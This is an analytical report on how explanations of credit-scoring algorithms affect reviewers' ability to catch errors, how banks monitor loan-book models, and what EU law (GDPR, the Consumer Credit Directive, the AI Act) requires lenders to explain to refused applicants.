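*Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) tested all three kinds of error on 8,860 UK adults. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial services regulator, published the study. For each of five applicant profiles, participants imagined that they had applied for a credit card, read the lender's decision and chose whether to accept or challenge it. The researchers told them to treat each profile as correct, warned them that the lender's algorithm could make errors, and paid them for right answers. The algorithm was a decision tree built from real credit files to predict missed payments.

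The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four types of explanation:

- The data overview listed six facts available to the algorithm, with their sources and the averages for past applicants, but not how the algorithm used them.
- The feature explanation listed only the facts the algorithm had used, how important each was, and whether it helped or hurt the application.
- The combined explanation added the sources and averages to the feature explanation.
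- The last type also gave the exact rule, such as rejecting anyone with more than 0.5 debt collection accounts.

Two of the five decisions were correct. In the wrong-data case, the algorithm counted a debt collection account although the applicant's profile showed none. In the overreliance case, the applicant did have a debt collection account, but the algorithm refused them because of it alone, despite an income of £180,000 and light use of credit. In the ignored-feature case, the algorithm left income out of the decision and refused someone who earned £280,000.

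The table shows the percentage of participants who judged each refusal correctly.

| Refusal | Data overview | Features | Combined | Combined plus rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 94 | 95 | 93 | 93 |
| Wrong data | 92 | 94 | 95 | 93 |
| Overreliance on one feature | 77 | 71 | 71 | 59 |
| Ignored feature | 51 | 40 | 36 | 31 |

People who saw the rule were 18 percentage points less likely to catch the overreliance than people who saw the data overview, and 20 points less likely to catch the ignored feature. The rule itself caused only part of the gap, since adding it to the combined explanation lowered detection by 12 points in the overreliance case and 5 in the ignored-feature case.

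About 6% of people with the data overview wrongly challenged the correct refusal, and about 7% of those with the rule did, so this wasn't just a general reluctance to challenge decisions. If these are the false-alarm rates, d′ for the overreliance case fell from about 2.3 to 1.7, which means people with the rule were worse at telling a bad refusal from a good one. These figures are rough because there was only one correct refusal, and it was easy to recognize, as the applicant had four debt collections and had used 96% of their credit limit.

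Participants were more confident in the groups that performed worse. With the data overview, 72% of participants felt confident that they could challenge a wrong decision, compared with 76% to 78% in the other groups. The share who thought they had enough information was 62% with the data overview and 78% with the rule. If a bank chose an explanation by asking its staff which one gave them enough information, it could easily choose the least helpful one.

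### Why the rule may have done harm

Belton and colleagues offer two hypotheses, one of which is that an error is easier to see when there is less to read. In the wrong-data case, the feature explanation listed only the false debt record, while the data overview listed it among six facts. This advantage could disappear with an algorithm that uses more facts, because the feature explanation gives more details about each fact.

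The other hypothesis is that people who know the algorithm's logic check whether the algorithm followed it and stop asking whether the logic makes sense. A participant who sees one debt collection account and a rule against having more than 0.5 accounts can confirm that 1 is greater than 0.5 and accept the refusal. The researchers call these hypotheses speculative, and they did not design the experiment to test them.

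Another possibility is that the data overview worked better simply because it drew people's attention to the best argument against the refusal. In the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025), the feature explanation that participants read is identical in the wrong-data and overreliance cases, and gives one debt collection account as the most important fact. All participants could find the applicant's £180,000 income in the profile, but only the data overview repeated it in the explanation, next to an average of £43,166.

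The 92% figure for wrong data is probably too high for a bank. Participants had the true facts on the same page and knew they could trust them, whereas a loan officer may have only the credit bureau's version. In addition, three of the five decisions were wrong, and people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

The results for the ignored feature are also hard to interpret, because the researchers counted a decision as wrong if it differed from their own prediction of whether the applicant would miss a payment. The applicant who earned £280,000 also had a late payment, had used 80% of their credit limit and had paid off only 2% of their credit. A careful lender might refuse this person, so some people who accepted the refusal may have had good reasons.

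Belton and colleagues also caution that they tested a simplified algorithm, one product and only a few errors, and presented every explanation as a table. Lenders often use charts for feature attribution, and charts might work differently.

### Charts and chatbots in loan experiments

Cau and Spano compared the four methods on a different task, asking 288 lay people to approve or reject eight loans. Some worked alone, some saw a model's prediction with its confidence and overall accuracy, and the rest also got one type of explanation. Participants with the model learned that it was 83% accurate, but it was right about only five of the eight loans because the researchers wanted to see whether people would rely on it too much.

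People followed the model 72%, 73% and 85% of the time on the three loans it got wrong. The highest figure was for a loan that the model confidently recommended approving. These figures combine people who saw explanations and people who didn't, so they don't show whether explanations made people more likely to follow the model's mistakes.

No type of explanation significantly improved accuracy in the main test. Counterfactuals came closest (p = 0.015, against the researchers' threshold of 0.01), even though participants found them harder to understand than the feature charts.

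He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, measured more directly how explanations affect people who are right when the model is wrong. Their 306 participants judged ten loans. They first decided alone, then saw the model's recommendation and could change their answer. The model was right 70% of the time.

One group saw only the recommendation. Another had a dashboard with five explanation tools, including SHAP, counterfactuals and a way to change the applicant's details and rerun the model. Others got the same explanations through a chat, either by choosing from set questions or by typing freely to GPT-4, a large language model.

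| Group | Switched to the model's answer when it was right | Kept their own right answer when the model was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 35% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% |
| Chat with set questions | 60% | 23% | 67% |
| Chat with GPT-4 | 48% | 11% | 63% |

Explanations made people much more likely to abandon a right answer. They also made people more willing to accept good advice, although this difference was statistically significant only for the chat with set questions. The two effects largely cancelled out, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

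The GPT-4 group took 62 minutes on average, compared with 22 for the group without explanations, but had the poorest grasp of which facts influenced the model's output. He et al. suggest that the explanations created an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand something better than they do. They added the GPT-4 group after planning the rest of the study, so this result needs repeating.

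### Explanations written as prose

A language model can turn the reasons for a decision into a persuasive paragraph. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, September 2026) reports on an experiment in which such paragraphs did worse than recommendations alone. An earlier paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), covers the same experiment, which was about new ideas for solving social problems, not loans.

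In one experiment, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about which of 48 proposals should advance in a competition. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. Those who saw a recommendation were 19% more likely to make the decision the AI recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. They followed the AI more when the rationale was persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria.

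Both versions of the paper suggest that the rationales had no benefit, but the evidence that they made decisions worse is less settled and depends partly on the version. In the 2025 paper, both groups with AI made better decisions than people working alone, and the rationales increased compliance without further improving quality. The newer version that Wright quotes concludes that bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not. It also reports that the rationales led evaluators to reject substantially more proposals that an expert panel would have advanced.

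If the result holds for loans, a bank that adds written reasons to its model's output could increase wrong refusals, which it seldom discovers.

Explanations may also help and harm the same person. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues had 200 people classify prices with an AI's help, and gave some of them feature-based explanations. The explanations made the AI seem more transparent. Seeing the AI as more transparent was directly associated with following wrong advice less often. But it was also associated with trusting the AI's competence more and holding it more responsible for the decision, and people with those attitudes followed wrong advice more often. The researchers randomised only the explanations, so the links between attitudes and behaviour could have other causes.

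### Explanations that misdescribe the model

The explanations of the applicant's refusal have so far described the model correctly, but an explanation can also misrepresent how the model reached its result. A reviewer who trusts such an unfaithful explanation may check the wrong part of the file.

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that this problem is built into methods that explain a complex model after the fact. These methods either use a simpler second model or estimate how important each fact was. If the second model matched the original exactly, people could understand the original and wouldn't need a separate explanation. So the explanation must either differ from the model or have unknown accuracy.

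This objection is stronger against explanations of deep neural networks, the paper's main subject, than against explanations of many credit models. A bank that uses logistic regression can show the exact calculation. Even when a model combines hundreds of decision trees, a counterfactual explanation can be perfectly accurate, because anyone with access to the model can change the fact in question and run it again. The counterfactual leaves out most of what the model does, but a reviewer may not need the rest.

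A feature chart can also mislead when it contains no errors. Suppose the bank compares the applicant, whose predicted risk is 12%, with people it approved, whose average risk is 4%, instead of with all applicants. The contributions must now add up to the difference of 8 percentage points. The debt collection might account for 7, the card use for 1 and the income for nothing, because approved applicants earn about as much as this one. The income no longer appears to count in the applicant's favour, although the model hasn't changed.

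A bank can also choose which of several true counterfactuals to show. Cau and Spano showed three for each loan. The applicant at 12% might fall below the cut-off without the debt collection account, or with a monthly income €500 higher. If the debt belongs to someone else and the screen shows only the income counterfactual, the reviewer has no reason to open the debt record.

Sometimes the explanation software is faulty. A bank might update its credit model and forget to update the program that explains it, so the chart describes last year's model. Reviewers can do a simple check by adding the SHAP contributions to the average, which should give the estimate. If the screen shows 12% but the sum is 9%, something is wrong. A chart can pass this check and still contain the excessive 5 points for the €40 phone bill.

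Deliberate manipulation is harder to catch. When SHAP fills gaps with values from other people, it often runs the model on improbable applicants, such as a 19-year-old with 25 years of credit history. A dishonest provider could write code that recognises such combinations and scores them by income alone, while scoring real applicants partly by postcode. The chart would then show income as the main reason for a refusal. A reviewer with one file couldn't detect this, but an auditor could by comparing real applicants who differ mainly in their postcode.

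Providers may have an incentive to leave sensitive facts out of an explanation, because people react to what it mentions. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes an experiment in which participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override an AI when the explanation highlighted gender than when it highlighted facts relevant to the task. These overrides were no more accurate, so showing gender did not help people decide which recommendations to change. Hiding it would reduce overrides without making the system fairer.

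### Why loan evaluators did better

These results seem to conflict with *The Power of Disagreement*, in which evaluators of real loan applications made better overrides when they saw the algorithm's rationale. Expertise may explain the difference, since Belton, Cau and He and their colleagues all tested lay people, but it isn't clear how much it matters. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, an earlier version of the study of innovation proposals, found similar effects among experts and non-experts, and none of these studies gave loan officers and lay people the same files and explanations.

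The information in the applicant's file probably matters more. In Lu and Zhang's microloan experiment, explanations helped only evaluators who also had extensive information about the applicant. Participants in the FCA study had six facts per applicant, and those in the other two loan experiments had eleven, so when an explanation drew their attention to something unusual, they had little to compare it with.

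Whether explanations help may depend most on the type of error. The loan evaluators did best when the algorithm's recommendation seemed to contradict its own reasons. In the FCA's overreliance case, the recommendation matched the reasons: the explanation listed a debt collection account that counted against the applicant, and the algorithm refused the applicant. The logic was bad even though it was consistent, and the rule made the consistency easier to see.

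How often the system is right also affects whether an explanation helps. Figures from He and colleagues allow a rough calculation for cases in which a person first disagrees with the model. If the model is right in 90% of these disagreements, people with no explanation would end up with the right answer in about 37% of them (0.9 × 0.35 + 0.1 × 0.57), compared with 56% for people who had the chat with set questions. If a malfunction leaves the model right in only 20% of disagreements, people with no explanation would be right about 53% of the time, and people with the chat 30%.

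A bank that tested the chat only on a working model would therefore see its benefit but not its drawback. However, the algorithm's accuracy can't fully explain the loan evaluators' success, because they became better at choosing when to disagree with it rather than just following it more.

In He and colleagues' study, asking participants to decide before they saw the model's output did not stop them from abandoning many right answers. In another version of the chat, which also reminded people of the facts behind their first decision, they kept their right answer against wrong advice only 26% of the time.

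## What monitoring of the whole loan book can find

Counting the defaults among 1,000 borrowers with a predicted risk of 5% can show that they are now defaulting at 8%, which no analyst could tell from a single application. Banks have several such checks on the whole loan book, and the table gives a rough idea of how soon each one works and what it can find.

| Check | How soon | Can find | Can miss |
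|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted against actual defaults | 3 months to 3 years | Stale models, estimates that are too low | Wrong refusals |
| Shifts in scores and inputs | Days or weeks | Corrupted data, sudden coding errors, new kinds of applicant | Faults present from the start |
| Approval rates by group | Weeks or months | Proxy bias | Faults that harm all groups equally |
| Rerunning cases through another model | Same day | Coding and calculation errors | Bad data that both models share |
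| Override rates and reasons | Days or weeks | Bad rules and data that staff can see | Faults that staff can't see or can't override |
| Planted faulty files | Days or weeks | Reviewers who miss visible faults | Real faults in the model |

### Comparing predictions with defaults

The most direct check is to sort borrowers into bands by credit score and compare the defaults in each band with the forecast. In an example from the FDIC's credit card manual, a bank expects 1 in 20 borrowers with a certain score to turn bad, based on a credit bureau's figures, but finds that 5 in 20 do. If the score still ranks borrowers in the right order, the bank can keep it and assign a higher probability of default to each band.

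This check is slow. Many scoring models predict loan performance two or three years ahead, and waiting that long for results may be unsafe, according to *Credit Card Lending*, a handbook from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States. Banks therefore compare how new loans are doing with how the loans used to build the model were doing at the same age, starting at three months. Suppose 1% of the original loans were 60 days late after six months and 5% eventually defaulted. If 80 of 5,000 new loans are 60 days late after six months, instead of the expected 50, the bank can project a default rate of about 8%, assuming that loans still go bad at the same pace.

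A model can do well on the whole loan book but badly on applicants near the cut-off, where its score matters most. The OCC considers it prudent to set limits on deviation in advance, for each segment as well as for the whole book. Managers who see the results first may be tempted to decide that any deviation is acceptable.

This check can miss a fault when reviewers are good at catching the loans the model gets wrong. Suppose a model predicts that 5% of 1,000 applicants will default, but 8%, or 80 people, actually would. If loan officers refuse 40 applicants, including 35 who would have defaulted, the bank sees 45 defaults on 960 loans. That is 4.7%, close enough to the prediction that the model looks accurate.

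Wrong refusals don't show up in the loan book. Modellers usually make assumptions about how refused applicants would have behaved, a method called reject inference. The FDIC thinks lending to refused applicants just to improve the model would cost too much. But FICO's *Model Management Best Practices* suggests that if staff refuse many applicants whom the score would accept, the lender could approve a small portion of them to see how they turn out.

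A bank could do the same with the model's own refusals. With a gain of €600 on each repaid loan and a loss of €5,400 on each default, lending to 500 refused applicants with a predicted default rate of 12% would cost the bank about €60,000 if the model is right. If only 30 of them default instead of 60, the bank makes €120,000 and learns that it has been turning away good customers.

### Tracking shifts in scores

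A bank can compare current applicants' scores with those in the model's original data without waiting for anyone to default. The standard measure is the population stability index:

PSI = Σ(aᵢ − eᵢ) ln(aᵢ/eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the share of applicants the bank expects in score band i, aᵢ is the actual share, and ln is the natural logarithm. The index is zero if the shares match and grows as they diverge. In this example, the bank refuses everyone in the lowest band.

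| Score band | Expected | Actual | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(1.5) = 0.041 |
| Middle | 60% | 55% | −0.05 × ln(0.917) = 0.004 |
| Highest | 20% | 15% | −0.05 × ln(0.75) = 0.014 |

The total is about 0.06. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) attributes the customary thresholds to Lewis, an early writer on credit scoring. Lewis took a value below 0.1 to mean no substantial change, a value from 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial one. By that standard there has been no substantial change, even though the bank now refuses 300 of every 1,000 applicants instead of 200. If the other two bands shrank equally, the lowest band would have to reach about 33% of applicants before the index reached 0.1.

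Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, points out that banks use these thresholds without considering how often they cause false alarms or miss real changes. With three bands and 1,000 applicants, chance would push the index above 0.006 only about one time in 20, so a value of 0.06 almost certainly reflects a real change. With 60 applicants, chance would push it above 0.1 about one time in 20.

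In an earlier paper, du Pisanie and Visagie proposed an alternative measure, which compares the largest proportional change in any band with a limit the bank has chosen. Here the largest change is 50%, in the lowest band, which would exceed most sensible limits. But they also argue for leaving out groups that the bank always refuses, because accuracy there doesn't affect its profits. That would exclude the lowest band, where a malfunction might be causing the bank to refuse people wrongly.

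The index can't show why scores have shifted. The cause could be a coding error or an advertising campaign that attracted riskier applicants. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a model that counts recent credit enquiries against people. If a new lender enters the market and checks everyone's credit for its marketing, everyone gains an enquiry and looks riskier, although nobody's risk has changed. To narrow down the causes, a bank can keep a dated log of code changes, new cut-offs and economic events. The OCC handbook also describes this kind of log.

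Shifts in two inputs can cancel each other out, so banks also need to compare each input separately. Even then, they may miss a fault that was present from the start. Commonwealth Bank's calculator apparently entered $0 for some customers' housing costs from its launch in 2011. If the bank had used the first months of operation as its baseline, the zeros would have looked normal in 2015.

### Comparing approval rates between groups

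Approval rates by group can reveal proxy bias that a reviewer couldn't see in a single file, as long as there are enough applicants to rule out chance. A bank can calculate these rates without waiting for repayments. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, expects employers that automate recruitment to review their systems for bias every month, according to Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*. A large lender would have enough applicants to check monthly too.

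A bank can better distinguish discrimination from real differences between the groups by looking at people whose outcomes it already knows. Damen, Wiersma and colleagues, in *Explainable AI for EU AI Act compliance audits*, tested a simple credit model on 200 past loans and found that it rated 38 of the 165 good borrowers, or 23%, as bad risks. A bank could calculate this share separately for women and men. If it were 30% for women and 18% for men, the bank would have stronger grounds to investigate but no proof of discrimination, since the women might have had lower incomes. The test also covers only people who received a loan.

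### Running the same cases through another model

An independently written copy of a credit model should give exactly the same result as the original for every file. A single disagreement means one of the two has an error, which the lender can find the same day. A lender could catch a wrong date in its own code this way before anyone was refused a loan.

Comparing the model with a different one, which supervisors call benchmarking, is less precise. For example, a bank might compare its own score with a generic one from a credit bureau. The two will often differ because they use different data or methods, so the FDIC cautions that a difference doesn't necessarily mean the model is in error. A sudden change in how much they differ may be more informative. If the two scores normally lead to different decisions for 8% of applicants and this rises to 15% after a software update, the bank has good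 reason to look at the update.

Neither method catches bad data that goes into both models. If the bank's software drops the last digit of every income, a perfect copy of the model will repeat the mistake. A bank that buys its model may not be able to copy it. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve and other US bank regulators issued jointly in April 2026, acknowledges that vendors may withhold their code, data or methods. It still advises banks to monitor these models and compare their results with what happens to the loans.

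### Reading the overrides

Staff may start overriding a broken model months before any loan defaults. FICO notes that a rising override rate can mean that underwriters have lost confidence in a deteriorating model, or that they are using information the model doesn't include. But underwriters may also override scores because they misunderstand how the scores work. The FDIC says overrides may rise for a while after a bank introduces a new system, until staff learn to trust it.

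The rise may also be chance. A branch that makes 500 decisions a month and normally overrides 5% of them will average 25 overrides, with a standard deviation of about 5. In a typical month, a bank with 20 such branches should expect about one of them to be 10 or more overrides above or below its average, for example at 35.

The reasons staff give for overrides are more informative than the override rate. If staff normally write "one-off payment ignored" about once a month and then write it ten times in one month, the increase is almost certainly not due to chance, even if the total number of overrides has hardly changed.

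Some supervisors treat frequent overrides as evidence of a faulty model. *Input and Output Overrides*, a rule from the central bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE), requires banks to recalibrate or replace a model that staff override frequently and materially. Under this rule, the Chinese lender whose officers overturned so many refusals would probably have had to replace its model, although their changes improved the results only slightly. A high override rate can reflect the habits and incentives of the staff as much as the quality of the model.

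The OCC handbook describes a way to check whether staff overrides are sound. Applicants whom staff approve just below the cut-off should do better than those who barely passed it, because staff have picked the best of those who fell short. In the handbook's example, 8% of the loans just below the apparent cut-off went bad, compared with 5% just above it, which suggests the overrides were poor. However, staff had approved only 60 applicants in the lower band, so 8% is about five bad loans, compared with three at 5%. Even if the true rate were 5%, at least five loans would go bad by chance nearly one time in five.

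A low override rate is no evidence that the model works. Front-desk advisers in Germany can't override a red light, so a fault that gives good applicants a red light would leave the advisers' override rate at zero.

### Planting files with known faults

A bank can measure whether reviewers would catch a fault by hiding files with known faults among their normal cases and counting how many they challenge. The ICO's *Human review* lists a version of this test as an option for organisations that use AI to make decisions. They can use "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information to ensure that reviewers' input is meaningful. *Human review* also advises organisations to log every override with its reasons.

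If an analyst with a true hit rate of 60% reviews 40 planted files, the measured rate will usually be between 45% and 75%. Testing ten such analysts with 40 files each would measure their average hit rate to within about five percentage points. The bank must also count their false alarms.

The results may overstate how well reviewers detect faults in their ordinary work. Planting 40 faulty files among the 300 an analyst reviews each year would make faults much more common than usual, which tends to increase the share that reviewers catch. The bank can also plant only the kinds of faults it has thought of, and it makes sense to test reviewers only on faults that are visible in the file.

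### What supervisors found and asked for in 2025 and 2026

Banks told European supervisors in 2025 that they regularly monitored their AI models' performance and whether the results were plausible, according to the ECB's summary of its workshops. Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services* reports that about half of the 13 banks at the workshops had introduced dedicated policies or committees to oversee AI. The ECB noted that nobody had yet measured how effective such bodies were.

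American regulators have become less specific about what banks should check. Their 2026 guidance still covers ongoing monitoring and comparing forecasts with outcomes, but it no longer discusses override analysis, early-warning measures, specific benchmarking procedures or code checks in detail, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The OCC bulletin that announced the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew a 1997 guide to credit scoring models. The credit card handbook is not on the bulletin's list of withdrawn documents, so its detailed descriptions of these checks remain in place.

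The new guidance is not binding, and it does not cover simple arithmetic or fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. This might exclude a calculator like Commonwealth Bank's or a German traffic light that runs on fixed rules. Yet a wrong rent figure or a badly written rule can do as much harm as a faulty statistical model, and is often easier to find by checking many files.

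### Whether to move supervision away from single cases

There is a good argument for spending less on case review and more on these checks. Many faults can't be seen in an individual file, and reviewers often miss those that can. A program can compare declared and recorded rents in 100,000 files overnight, without the fatigue or overreliance on the model that can affect reviewers. The FDIC considers well-designed models usually more reliable than human judgment, and warns that too many overrides can cancel out the benefit of having a model.

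However, these checks mostly cover what is already in the bank's data. du Pisanie and colleagues point out that stability measures cannot identify factors outside the scorecard. If 20 of 10,000 applicants a year have a severance payment that the system ignores, and it wrongly refuses all of them, the refusal rate might rise from 20% to 20.2%. The rate often moves twice that much by chance. An adviser who meets one of these applicants can see that the refusal makes no sense and help while the applicant still needs the loan.

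Case review is more useful when the reviewer has information the model lacks. Staff who confirm dozens of results a day using the same data as the model add little, and their time would probably be better spent on monitoring. This is much less true of reviewers who meet the borrower or see the original documents. The OCC treats overrides as a sign that the model may be missing important information, so a bank that stopped reviewing cases would also lose one of its earliest warnings. Damen and colleagues similarly recommend that users keep reporting malfunctions after a system goes live.

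A bank could also have its analysts review a random sample of all files, not just the unclear cases. If 3% of all files were faulty, a sample of 100 would have a 95% chance of containing at least one faulty file. The analysts would still need the original documents and enough time to compare them with the data the model used.

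## What EU law requires lenders to explain to applicants

A refused applicant may be the only person who knows that a debt in the file belongs to someone else, but can't correct the mistake without learning that the lender counted the debt. Three EU laws give applicants a right to this kind of information: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, and the AI Act. Arroyo Amayuelas (2025), in *Automated processing of data in the granting of credits*, argues that the GDPR and the AI Act must complement the directive's rules.

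The table shows what lenders and credit bureaus must tell applicants. In the GDPR, a controller is the body that decides why and how to use personal data.

| Law | Who must explain | When | What the applicant must get |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | Controller | Around the time it obtains the data | Notice of any fully automated decisions, meaningful information about the logic involved, and the likely consequences |
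| GDPR, Article 15 | Controller | On request, normally within a month | The same information and a copy of their data |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 13 | Lender or broker | With a personalised offer | Notice that the offer comes from automated processing |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(9) | Lender | Without delay after a refusal | Notice of the refusal and any automated assessment, the right to a human assessment, and how to contest the decision |
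| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Lender | On request | A clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer (here, the bank) | On request | A clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |

The GDPR's rules on explaining a system's logic mainly cover decisions that a computer makes alone. If an analyst reads the file before refusing the loan, the lender may not owe this explanation under the GDPR, but it will under the directive, which covers any assessment that involves automated processing of personal data. The credit bureau may also owe an explanation. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, the EU's highest court ruled that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

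### The Dun & Bradstreet Austria judgment

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) set out what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, identified only as CK, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the bureau to explain its logic. The bureau challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything beyond what it had already told her. It had given her a score and said that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". The score indicated very good credit, which couldn't explain why the phone company had refused her. In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the bureau had broken the GDPR, but CK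 got no further information and had to go to court again to enforce the ruling.

The second court appointed an expert, who said the bureau should give CK her own data, the formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. The expert also wanted the bureau to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

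In February 2025, more than five years after CK won the first case, the CJEU ruled that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), she must be able to understand which of her data the bureau used and how. The controller must explain even a complex system concisely and in a way that is easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

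The court suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how much the result would have changed with different personal data. *Explaining Explainability* (Bauer, Gill and colleagues, 2025) interprets this as a counterfactual explanation.

The judgment gives applicants less help in checking whether an explanation is true. The Austrian court had asked whether CK should get enough information to check this herself. The CJEU required an account of what the system actually did, but did not say that applicants must be able to test that account. Applicants can check their personal data under a separate part of the right of access. The bureau would also have to explain why its actual assessment of CK differed from the good score it had sent her.

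A company can't refuse to explain just by claiming trade secrecy. If it thinks the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant can see. The CJEU rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access in such cases. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, further questions will arise about when and how companies should consult the authorities, and the authorities will have more work.

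### The Consumer Credit Directive

EU countries had to adopt laws implementing the directive by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2023). An applicant's rights therefore depend on the wording of the national law. If a country is late, an applicant generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private bank, although national courts must interpret existing law in line with it where possible. The GDPR applies whether or not the country has implemented the directive.

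The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) covers credit of up to €100,000 and some "buy now, pay later" contracts, according to Chambers and Partners. It would therefore cover the €10,000 loan in the running example. It excludes loans secured by a mortgage, so a home buyer would need to rely on the GDPR and other rules.

*Directive (EU) 2023/2225, Article 18* (2023) requires a lender's refusal notice to mention any automated assessment and tell the applicant how to contest the decision. The notice doesn't have to give detailed reasons, but the applicant can then ask for an explanation, give their own view and request a review. An applicant who never asks may not find out that the lender used the wrong data.

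The duty to explain falls on the lender even if a credit bureau calculated the score. A bank that knows only that the score was 480 can't explain the logic behind it, so it will need to get enough information from the bureau to do so.

Article 18 also limits the data lenders can use, and applicants can check the explanation against those limits. The data must be relevant and accurate, and the lender must verify it appropriately. It can't come from social networks or include the GDPR's special categories of data, such as health or religion. Lenders also can't base the assessment exclusively on credit history. If a bank says it refused someone because of one old debt and considered nothing else, the applicant might have grounds to object even if the debt is real. This rule wouldn't help if the bank also considered income but gave the debt more weight.

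### Whether Article 86 of the AI Act applies yet

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision about them. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. An applicant whose case went to an analyst could also qualify, because the decision doesn't have to be fully automated. But the right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so it may add little for an ordinary consumer loan and more for a mortgage.

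On one reading, Article 86 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, kept that date as the general start date but postponed the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain the main rules for high-risk systems. Article 86 is in another chapter, and the amended Article 113, which sets the start dates, doesn't postpone it. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, also links the later dates to those three sections.

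Alternatively, Article 86 may not apply in practice until 2 December 2027. It covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6(2), the rule that classifies credit scoring as high-risk, has been postponed. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists the classification rules among those that start in December 2027. Until then, a bank could argue that its credit model isn't legally high-risk.

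The amended Article 111 makes the later date more plausible for models already in use. If a high-risk system entered service before the Chapter III rules start, the Act applies to its operators, including deployers, only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. Article 111 makes an exception for the Act's prohibited practices but not for Article 86. So a credit model in use today either isn't high-risk yet or is a high-risk system that the Act doesn't yet cover. Either way, Article 86 would give applicants no right to an explanation before December 2027, and perhaps none afterwards if the bank never significantly changes the model's design.

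A court could still decide that the exemption was never meant to take away an applicant's right to an explanation, because the amending regulation's preamble describes the exemption mainly as a way to give providers more time and spare them new certification. Until a court settles this, applicants have a stronger case under the GDPR and the directive.

### One refusal, explained badly and well

Suppose the applicant at 12% asks the bank why it refused the loan. An inadequate reply might say:

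> Our automated credit assessment applies recognised statistical methods to your personal details, income and payment history. Your result did not meet our requirements. We cannot give further details because our method is a trade secret.

The applicant still doesn't know which facts the bank used or which one mattered most. Most people could not work this out even if the bank sent them the model's formula and weights, though an expert could use those to check the calculation.

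An adequate reply might say:

> We refused your application for a €10,000 loan because our computer system estimated a 12% risk that you would fall at least 90 days behind on payments. We normally refuse loans above 10%. No employee reviewed the decision. The system used three facts about you. A credit bureau told us that a debt of €40 in your name went to a collection agency in March 2025. This raised your estimated risk the most. Your credit card balance, at 70% of your limit, raised it slightly. Your monthly income of €4,500 lowered it. Without the debt collection, the estimate would have been 6% and we would have approved the loan. With average card use, it would have been 11% and we would still have refused. The estimate may be wrong if any of these facts is wrong or your circumstances are unusual. You can reply to this letter to ask for a copy of your data, tell us your side, and ask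 an employee to review the decision.

This would probably satisfy all three laws, if it is true. A real explanation would have to cover more facts, because the directive also requires lenders to consider expenses.

A bank could make an accurate letter misleading by choosing what to leave out. Bauer and colleagues warn that a bank might emphasise things applicants can change, such as their income, and play down an illegal pattern.

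### What an informed applicant could find

Applicants are well placed to notice wrong data. Someone who never had a €40 debt will see the mistake immediately.

Coding errors are harder to spot. In the invented example of Equifax's date error, a server counts a missed payment as 23 months old when it is 26. An applicant could catch this if the letter gave the payment's date and said that it fell within the past 24 months. If the letter said only that a missed payment had lowered the score, everything in it would look correct.

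Applicants can easily spot some flawed logic that affects them. The man with a large severance payment would know something was wrong if the bank said he had no income. But an applicant who really did owe the €40 could only argue that such a small bill shouldn't matter so much. They couldn't prove it, because they can't see other borrowers' repayment records. More detail about the rule won't necessarily help either. In the Financial Conduct Authority's experiment, extra detail made people worse at spotting bad logic.

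Discrimination is the hardest fault for an applicant to find. The directive's ban on using special categories of data doesn't cover sex, age or nationality. If a model used sex directly, an honest explanation would reveal it. If a model used postcodes, the applicant might learn that their postcode counted against them, but not that using postcodes excluded mostly immigrants. None of the explanation rights entitles an applicant to approval rates for each group.

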